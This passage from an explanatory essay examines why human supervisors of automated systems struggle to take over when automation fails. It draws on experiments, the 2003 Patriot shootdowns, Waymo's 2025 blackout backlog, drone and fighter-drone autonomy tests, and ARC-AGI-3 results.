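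Her slides include figures that show how quickly supervisors lose practice. Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, reported an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements (switches from automated to manual driving) in California in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. Over 12,000 miles a year, a supervising driver would have taken over about ten times at the 2015 rate and about twice at the 2017 rate. Driverless cars have improved greatly since then, but any supervisor gets less practice as the automation fails less often.

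This doesn't mean that more reliable automation is more dangerous. The accident rate is

accidents = failures of the automation × share that the supervisor does not recover

The figures below are invented.

| | Older automation | Newer automation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 hours | 100 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor recovers | 90% | 50% |
| Accidents in 100,000 hours | 10 | 5 |

The newer automation fails a tenth as often as the older one but only halves the number of accidents, because its supervisor is less ready to take over. Even if the supervisor never recovered a failure, the newer system would have ten accidents, the same as the older one. The conundrum is therefore a reason not to count on the supervisor when estimating safety, but it does not justify keeping automation unreliable.

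### Experiments on taking over

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants solved car-navigation problems with help from an expert system. The researchers compared five levels of automation: no help, recommendations, decisions that the person had to approve, decisions that the person could veto, and full automation. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

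People who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide after the failure and had poorer situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening and what it implies). They still knew the basic facts but understood less of what they meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information. Choosing a route on a computer is far simpler than recovering an aircraft, so the experiment is better evidence for this explanation than for how long the delay would be in a cockpit.

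In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or covered a later one. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

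| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help while it worked but hurt when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, as they explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

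The contrast was sharpest in six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids that also selected an action. The correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that people stay better prepared to take over when they have to choose the actions themselves. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured takeover, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

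The correlations are also based on rankings, which show the direction of an effect but not its size. A one-second delay and a one-minute delay could give the same result. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and none deliberately exposed people to automation failures in training. Professionals who have practised handling such failures might recover better.

### When an aid gives poor advice

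Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee independent judgement. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested this in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, using a computer aid for planning airline routes. The participants were 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, describe the pilots' half of the experiment. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours in the study, half of it learning to use the aid, and then decided what an aircraft should do in four situations. The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three designs:

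- In the sketching design, the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer calculated its arrival time, fuel use and best altitudes.
- In the constraint design, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic design, the computer also suggested a new route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

In the third situation, the researchers deliberately tested the aid outside its competence. Its route-finding program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it could recommend a route that was safe only if a storm moved exactly as predicted. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, and these pilots had the weather maps and could draw a different route, whichever design they were using.

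In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues report that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per design, the difference could be as small as four pilots against one, so the exact ratio matters less than the pattern. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* concludes that a computer's suggestion early in the process can influence how people assess the situation and compare the alternatives, so a poor suggestion can strongly encourage a poor decision.

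Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe the aid as improving average performance in finding fuel-efficient routes, but sometimes making decisions worse when its advice was brittle. An airline would therefore have to weigh many small savings against an occasional bad route that its staff were less likely to reject.

When seeing a computer's advice first influences reviewers, their approval becomes a weaker safeguard, much as a second sensor is less useful if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose the advice is poor in one case out of 100. If reviewers miss 10% of the poor advice, one case in 1,000 goes wrong. If seeing the advice first makes them miss 40%, four in 1,000 go wrong, even though a qualified person approved every decision.

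### A conflicting result from a nuclear control room

Most of the evidence so far comes from simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied professional operators doing realistic work in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system. The researchers compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation and recorded how the crews responded when a valve failed to close.

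Crews with more automation were not significantly worse at handling the valve, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working. The crews never had to recover from a failure of the automation itself.
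- The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.
- The operators' own ratings indicated that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.
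- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit of automation in normal work with its cost after a failure.

The objection about the valve is the strongest. An aid that still works may well help a crew deal with broken equipment, but this is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself is wrong. Supervisors face broken equipment too, however, so the result is useful evidence against the claim that more automation always makes people perform worse in an emergency.

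*Impact of Automation*, Balfe's realistic study of a complex control environment, had similar results. It reports that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in disrupted periods as well as normal ones, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning say they prefer to build knowledge through prototypes and experiments in complex workplaces rather than rely mainly on models "of questionable predictive value".

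There is fair evidence that automation of simple tasks leaves people less ready to take over when it fails. It is much less certain how far training and realistic surroundings reduce this effect. Wickens and colleagues agree that the effect in complex workplaces remains an open question.

### How delay turns an error into damage

Even a short delay can matter a great deal if the system is dangerous enough. Scharre defines an autonomous system's damage potential as the harm it could do between the time it starts to fail and the time a person corrects it. A simplified version is

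damage = harm per minute × minutes from failure to correction

The harm per minute depends on the task and the surroundings. A self-driving car on a closed track is less dangerous than the same car on a crowded street. The delay depends partly on how people control the system:

| Arrangement | What the person does | When the person can correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action before the system continues | Before the next action |
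| On the loop | Watches and can intervene | After noticing and understanding the error |
| Out of the loop | Cannot supervise or intervene during the task | After the task ends |

In a hypothetical example, an automatic gun starts shooting at the wrong targets, firing once every five seconds. Its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice the problem, 25 to understand it and 15 to stop the gun, which fires about 12 times in that minute. If the gun had to wait for approval before each shot, the supervisor might still approve the first one by mistake but could refuse the second after seeing the result. If the gun carried only eight rounds, it would run out before the supervisor stopped it.

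Scharre sees a human supervisor mainly as a way to limit damage, since the supervisor may not realise that the system is failing until it has already done some harm. He also warns that the option to intervene can be "merely the illusion of control", as when an inattentive driver is given a steering wheel at motorway speed in heavy traffic.

A software fault increases the total damage because every copy of the system has it. If ten guns in the example share the fault and one supervisor has to stop them one at a time, the last gun keeps firing long after the first has stopped. Scharre argues that armed forces should assess how much damage all the identical weapons in use at one time could do together.

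### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot system defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where it has to distinguish enemy missiles from friendly aircraft. The logic was not originally built for those conditions, and Hawley considered it too brittle for use against aircraft.

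The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each interception, so the crews switched it on. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came away very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned about the general problem in an unpublished 1992 paper.

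In the first shootdown, in March 2003, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed crews to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready status. They wanted to give people a second look, but the effect of this added step depended on the mode. In automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready allowed the system to fire.

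In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. When the Patriot missile neared the false target's predicted position, its seeker detected a US Navy F-18 there. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

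In Scharre's terms, the harm from one wrong action was extreme and the time to correct it was very short. An operator could abort the missile in flight, but only if they realised in that time that the target was false. Commanders had sensibly put the human check before launch, but it failed because the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what "ready" would do in that mode.

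An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he saw hindsight bias in the board's reasoning. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented a third shootdown but, as Hawley noted, it effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission.

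Major General Michael Vane later asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect crews to do this reliably. He concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. This is one expert's interpretation, and the preface to his report describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Still, the order to bring the launchers to ready shows that a person can be alert and in charge without understanding what the system is about to do.

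### One supervisor for many vehicles

Operators of driverless vehicles save money by having each person supervise many of them. The average number of people busy at once is

people busy = vehicles × minutes per request ÷ minutes between requests from each vehicle

Suppose 100 vehicles each need two minutes of help every two hours. Helping them keeps about 1.7 people busy on average (100 × 2 ÷ 120). If a single event causes each vehicle to need help every ten minutes instead, it keeps 20 people busy (100 × 2 ÷ 10).

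The company would need more than two people even on an ordinary day, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the time each one takes varies in the usual way assumed in queueing theory, the average waits are:

| People on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | about 27 seconds |
| 4 | about 5 seconds |

During the event, four people could answer only two requests a minute, so even this seemingly generous staffing would give each of the 100 vehicles an answer only about once every 50 minutes. If a vehicle can drive for ten minutes after an answer before it needs another, it would spend the other 40 waiting or receiving help, and about 80 of the 100 vehicles would be standing still at any moment.

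The ordinary staffing level is enough only if the vehicles have unrelated problems at different times. When a shared cause, like the wind over Docklands, affects many vehicles at once, more of them need help than the supervisors can handle, which Woods calls saturation.

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it has understood the situation. The worker answers, but the car continues to drive itself.

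Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a spike, which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. News reports and residents' videos showed cars stopped at junctions with traffic stuck around them. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The designers had planned for dark traffic lights, but they had not adequately planned for so many cars requesting confirmation about them at the same time. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It also planned to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

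The 7,000 crossings show that the cars got through most dark traffic signals. How well the service coped is unclear, because Waymo did not report how many cars stopped or how long they waited. The company also had an interest in emphasising the successes, although its explanation of the backlog fits what reporters and residents saw.

The US Air Force faces a harder version of this problem because it wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft such as the YFQ-42A. Suppose a pilot directs four of them and each needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, which takes up 20% of the pilot's time. If during an attack each aircraft needs 30 seconds of attention every minute, directing all four would occupy two pilots full-time, and the one pilot also has to fly an aircraft and avoid the enemy.

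Unlike a taxi, a jet cannot stop while it waits for a reply, and if the radio link fails, the pilot won't receive its request. Each aircraft therefore needs a safe default action for every request it might send, and the pilot needs to know those defaults. Planners should also set the number of aircraft per pilot by the busiest minutes they expect, because an average over a whole mission doesn't show when requests coincide.

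Letting a single answer apply to many vehicles is one way to reduce the supervisor's load. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people will have neither the time nor the capacity to watch every automated process in detail. He proposes interfaces for occasional, temporary interventions, after which the automation resumes. A person might pause a process, control it by hand or change a threshold.

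With such an interface, a Waymo supervisor could tell every car in the affected district to treat dark signals as four-way stops for the next hour and not to ask for confirmation. One instruction would replace hundreds of answers. But a wrong instruction would affect every car at once, which is the combined damage that concerns Scharre. The supervisor could try the instruction on a few cars first if there were time. Herrmann's proposal is conceptual, so it does not show how much such interfaces would help in practice.

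### Keeping people ready

Partial automation gives the person an active part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This supports leaving people some decisions, as the 2014 meta-analysis also suggests, although responding quickly to a monitoring task is not the same as taking over successfully.

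Partial automation can leave people doing routine tasks that reliable automation would do better. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation that gave the benefits without making people somewhat less ready to take over. People also cannot approve every decision in a defence against a large missile attack. Hawley accepts that defending against such attacks requires a high level of automation, and that operators who supervise it too closely could prevent it from working.

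Partial automation may not keep drivers engaged. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on. Some found a less suitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A driver who only has to watch the road has a much less active role than a pilot who must decide whether to fire.

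Another remedy is to have the computer check a plan for problems after a person has made it. Endsley wrote in the U.S. Air Force report that such aids work much better than those that recommend a decision, because the computer's feedback comes too late to bias the person's initial judgement. The computer can also quickly simulate the plan under many conditions and show where it fails. In the flight-planning experiment, for example, it could have shown a pilot how close the chosen route would come to the storm if the forecast was slightly wrong.

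An aid that only checks a person's plans may work poorly when time is short. In research on in-flight emergencies, such an aid significantly harmed performance and increased workload, because the pilot had to produce a complete plan before getting any help. The researchers concluded that the aid had to suggest safe routes itself. A reasonable compromise would be an aid that critiques plans during ordinary work and suggests them in an emergency, showing the assumptions behind each suggestion.

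Practice in manual control addresses the loss of skill only if it covers the skills that have weakened. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still read instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. An hour of steering by hand would do little to improve these skills.

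Simulators can let supervisors practise on far more failures than they meet in real operations. A supervisor who meets one real failure every two years could practise on one a month, or 24 in the same period. But instructors can only programme failures they have thought of, so simulator practice has the same limitation as testing. Hawley noted how hard it is to train for extreme situations, which most need a skilled person.

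Hawley also criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills, which made the operators brittle in the same way as the software. He recommended training on difficult cases that force trainees to work out what is happening and learn when to distrust the system. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when crews faced something they had not practised.

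## Whether learning systems and general-purpose AI remove the brittleness

If supervisors often cannot take over in time, one alternative is software that needs them less. In 2015 Endsley expected human intervention to decline as autonomy improved, but not to disappear. The U.S. Air Force report also predicted that most applications over the following 30 years would be semi-autonomous, with software handling some functions and people handling others.

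Engineers have since put much effort into software that can work out a response to situations nobody listed. The four main methods all still rely on assumptions.

| Approach | What it generalises over | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Training in widely varied simulations | Conditions similar to the simulated ones | The simulator includes every effect that matters |
| Adapting the controller in flight | Wind, loads or damage that change how the aircraft moves | The aircraft has enough control left, and its sensors report its motion correctly |
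| Planning from a model of the world | Sequences of actions that nobody rehearsed | The model predicts the consequences well, and there is time to plan |
| Reasoning with a general-purpose AI model | Objects and instructions related to anything in a vast body of text and images | That knowledge applies to this vehicle in this place |

### Training in varied simulations

A controller trained on one simulated aircraft may fail on a real one that is slightly heavier. Engineers therefore use a method called domain randomisation, in which they randomly vary the simulated aircraft's weight, motors and surroundings during training. No fixed response suits all the variations, so the controller has to learn to infer the aircraft's characteristics from how it reacts.

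In *RAPTOR* (2025), Jonas Eschmann, Dario Albani and Giuseppe Loianno generated 1,000 different simulated quadcopters, trained a separate controller for each, and then trained one small neural network to imitate all 1,000 controllers. Without further training, the network flew 10 real quadcopters weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, frames and propellers. Someone usually has to tune a conventional controller for each quadcopter.

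A thousand examples cover a range thinly when many properties vary at once. If ten properties vary independently, only one simulated aircraft in 1,024 will be in the upper half of the range for all ten, so a set of 1,000 will contain about one. The network has to generalize to such combinations from other examples, and it has no examples of effects that the simulator leaves out, such as ice on the propellers.

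*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned controller that outperformed human champions at the task it was trained for but was more brittle than they were outside it. The racing drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three champions. But the champions could carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, whereas Swift had not been trained to. Swift's vision system also depended on the track looking as it had in training, while the human pilots coped with changes in lighting.

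### Controllers that adapt in flight

An adaptive controller changes its own settings during the flight. In a simplified case, a drone accelerates according to

acceleration = b × command + d

where b is the strength of its controls and d is an unknown push, such as wind. The controller keeps an estimate of d, subtracts it from what it asks of the motors, and corrects the estimate after each measurement:

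new estimate of d = old estimate + rate × (measured acceleration − predicted acceleration)

If the wind pushes at 2 metres per second squared and the rate is 0.3, each update removes 30% of the remaining error. After ten updates, the controller has cancelled about 97% of the push without being given any information about the wind.

The same rule can destroy the drone if b has the wrong sign, for example because a technician reversed a connection. Each correction then adds to the push, and after ten updates the drone would be accelerating at nearly 28 metres per second squared if its motors were powerful enough. Adaptation also cannot produce more force than the motors can deliver. The drones at Docklands were already running their motors at full power, so a better controller would have had little left to adjust.

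Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues combined adaptation with learning in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022). From 12 minutes of flight data, a neural network learned several patterns of aerodynamic force that recur in different winds. In flight, the controller left the patterns alone and adjusted only how much of each to add:

unexplained force ≈ a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + …

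The training flights took place in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, but the drone still followed its path closely at 12.1 metres per second, where the force of the wind is about four times as great. According to Caltech, where the researchers worked, its errors were 2.5 to 4 times smaller than those of comparable adaptive controllers without the network. This is evidence of good performance beyond the training conditions, although the test took place in a wind tunnel and the new condition was a stronger version of a familiar one.

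Damage to the aircraft is a harder test. In 2008 the avionics company Rockwell Collins reported that its adaptive controller had landed a small uncrewed model of an F/A-18 fighter after the model lost about 60% of its right wing in flight. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. The account comes from the manufacturer, and engineers chose the damage and its timing, so the demonstration shows that recovery from severe damage is possible but not how often it would succeed.

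The oldest example comes from the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive control system that adjusted the gain, which is how far the control surfaces moved in response to an error. On that aircraft's 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, pilot Michael Adams drifted off his heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He came out of the spin at 118,000 feet in a steep dive, and the control system then began to oscillate. According to NASA, the oscillation prevented the system from reducing the gain as the air grew thicker. The aircraft pitched more and more violently until it broke up, killing Adams.

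Between the end of the spin and about 65,000 feet, the force produced by a given movement of a control surface increased roughly eightfold, according to a calculation for a standard atmosphere. The adaptive system was designed to handle this change. The accident board attributed the original loss of control to the pilot being distracted, misreading an instrument and possibly having vertigo. It also found that an electrical disturbance had degraded the controls. The adaptive system did not cause the spin, but it failed in the extreme conditions that followed.

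Endsley also warned that if systems keep learning in service, aircraft of the same type may learn different things. Such a fleet would be less likely to fail all at once from a shared fault. But 3,000 safe flights by one aircraft would be weaker evidence that another is safe, because the two would no longer be running the same controller.

### What the Air Force's drones did in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with its fighters, have an autopilot to keep them stable and mission autonomy software to turn an order into a series of manoeuvres. When Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, the company emphasised that the aircraft was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*).

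The tests became more ambitious in 2026. In July the YFQ-44A completed a live-fire test against a simulated target beyond the operator's line of sight, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). By September the General Atomics FQ-42A, whose name lacks the Y that marks a prototype, was flying alongside crewed fighters, but trials of the two working as a team were still to come, according to *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026).

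In early October an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, from the cockpit. The pilot sent broad tactical instructions and left the jet to work out how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The jet performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Singsit's (2026) *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the pilot kept the higher-level tactical decisions and that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or name the autonomy software.

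On 26 October several of the aircraft flew in formation and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range. Shield AI supplied the software, Hivemind. Stassis (2026) described the flight as the first of its kind in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

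These flights support the first half of Endsley's forecast. In 2015, pilots on the ground controlled most of the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft by hand or by directing them from waypoint to waypoint. Eleven years later, a fighter pilot could give an uncrewed jet a task and leave the flying to it. But almost all the evidence comes from the Air Force and its suppliers, and it concerns planned tests. None of the published accounts describes how the software dealt with something its designers had missed.

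The October flight with the F-22 also involved one pilot and one uncrewed aircraft, so it could not show whether a pilot can handle several uncrewed aircraft that need attention at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists other questions the Air Force still has to answer, including the limits of the drone's tactical autonomy, how it performs under electronic interference and what it does when it can no longer receive instructions. Weapons authorisation needs separate testing.

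General Atomics attributed the YFQ-42A's crash in April to the autopilot, which runs beneath the mission software, so better mission software would not have prevented it. Flights resumed about a month later with revised software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response supported a policy of accepting more risk in testing to reduce it in operations. This policy is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft if the tests are varied enough to expose failures.

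Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Fast updates would let engineers fix unexpected behavior before it happened again. But each update restarts the count of failure-free flights. If a version makes ten flights without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in four.

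### Puzzles with unknown rules

A more direct way to test how software handles novelty is to give it a problem whose rules it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced interactive puzzles that do this. At each turn the software receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting.

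ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games before the launch, and people could solve every game. The test's score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A system gets no extra credit for beating the human figure, and later levels count for more, according to The Decoder. A score of 60% therefore does not mean the system solved 60% of the games.

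When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best verified score on the games that ARC Prize keeps private was about 0.5%. By July it had reached 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Such models can therefore deal with at least some unfamiliar rules.

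The score also depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
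| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it treats them all alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside an older model's 7.8%, though the two figures came from different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving reasoning and condensing the history tripled the older model's scores. It shows that model solving all six levels of one game, whereas no model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness.

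For someone building a vehicle, the difference between the columns matters more than either figure. The same model went from moderate to nearly perfect scores after a change in what it could remember. Engineers who put such a model in a robot would have to test the complete system, because a small change to the surrounding software could matter as much as a new model.

Astra succeeded largely by building a model of each game and planning with it. It recorded the positions of objects and the effects of actions in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial in which it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues built the same procedure into a harness called Schema, which has a model do the following:

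1. It decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program.
3. It tests the program against everything that has happened so far and revises it where the predictions fail.
4. It searches for a winning plan inside the program, then carries it out.

ARC Prize has not verified the reported score of about 99% on the public games. The score also counts the better result for games that scored low and were rerun with a second model. The procedure is still a convincing answer to a narrow form of brittleness. A system that uses it could discard a rule when the rule's predictions failed, whereas Watchkeeper's designers fixed the meaning of a low altimeter reading in advance.

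### From puzzles to vehicles

ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules and do not represent real-world complexity. An aircraft differs from these games in several ways that matter for safety.

The games pause until the player acts, but a jet flying at 250 metres per second travels a kilometre in the four seconds a model might take to choose an action. The largest models also run in data centres, so an aircraft that relied on one would lose access to it if the radio link failed.

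Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels, but it still had to try things to find out what they did. Trial and error does little harm in a game, but a pilot cannot safely use it to learn how an aircraft stalls at 50 metres.

The grid is also complete and accurate, whereas the images from Ingenuity's last flight lacked information it needed because the sand had too few pebbles. Better reasoning about the images could not have supplied that information. Longer plans are also less reliable when the rules are uncertain. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step plan has only about a 60% chance of going as predicted. Replanning after each step helps, as long as no step has done irreversible damage.

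Finally, an average score is a poor measure of the rare failures that dominate an accident record. Even if 99.9% were a success rate for flights, which it is not, it would mean losing one aircraft in every 1,000 flights.

Tests on real machines in 2025 gave mixed results. The company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. After training in about 100 homes, the model did about as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is the developer's own result, but it suggests that variety in training data can substitute for knowledge of a particular place.

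In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues tested models of the same general type by making small changes to simulated tasks that the models did well. Changes such as moving the camera or starting the robot's arm in a different position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. High scores on the original tasks had also hidden how little the wording of the instructions affected what the models did. The models had apparently learned which movements went with which scene.

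General-purpose language models did poorly at directing a robot in *Butter-Bench* (2025), by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Each model controlled a robot vacuum cleaner through a series of household errands related to delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning movements in several steps and understanding what the people around them needed. Models have improved greatly since then, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so the 40% is not a good estimate of what a model could do in late 2026.

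In *See, Point, Fly* (2025), Chih Yao Hu and colleagues used a vision-language model to choose where a drone should fly. The model marks a point on the camera image, and ordinary software converts the point into a movement. They reported success on about 93% of tasks in real flights, without training the model to fly. This division of labour is sensible because the model identifies objects while a conventional controller keeps the drone stable. But a small quadcopter can hover while it waits for the model's output, and an aeroplane cannot.

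### Designing for unexpected events as a class

Most of this work tries to reduce the number of unplanned situations. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that some will always remain, because people will invent new objects after a system is built, use the system in settings its developers did not know, and attack it in places the developers did not expect. Several events that developers overlooked may also occur together. The paper therefore proposes that engineers prepare for unexpected situations in general, by giving systems behaviours that do not depend on knowing what has gone wrong.

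Their opening example is a photograph of Japanese motorists in 2011 turning round at the sight of a tsunami. Few of them can have rehearsed this, but "get away from danger" was enough. A machine could have similar rules, such as slowing down when it cannot understand what is happening. Other software would define what counts as danger or confusion, and what slowing down means for a particular vehicle. The proposal includes other abilities:

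- The system probes an unfamiliar object, for example by nudging a box to find out whether it is empty.
- It notices that it has been in the same state before, or that an action did not have the intended effect.
- It copies others, as when a car joins a queue because the empty lane beside it is probably blocked.
- It lets people help even when it has not detected a problem, for instance by allowing a control centre to stop it.

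Noticing failed actions would have helped on WK006. Its computer had recorded a landing, but the aircraft kept flying and descending for almost a minute afterwards. A general rule to check that a detected event has its expected effects would have exposed the contradiction, even if the rule included nothing specific to cloud or lasers.

Other parts of the proposal are harder to apply to aircraft. An aeroplane cannot slow down indefinitely, and probing may be dangerous. Copying others can spread a mistake through a fleet. A system following the rules also has to detect that something is wrong, so it is prone to missed detections and false alarms, like any runtime monitor. Marron and colleagues call their list preliminary. They compiled it from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, and did not test whether a system that followed it would have fewer accidents.

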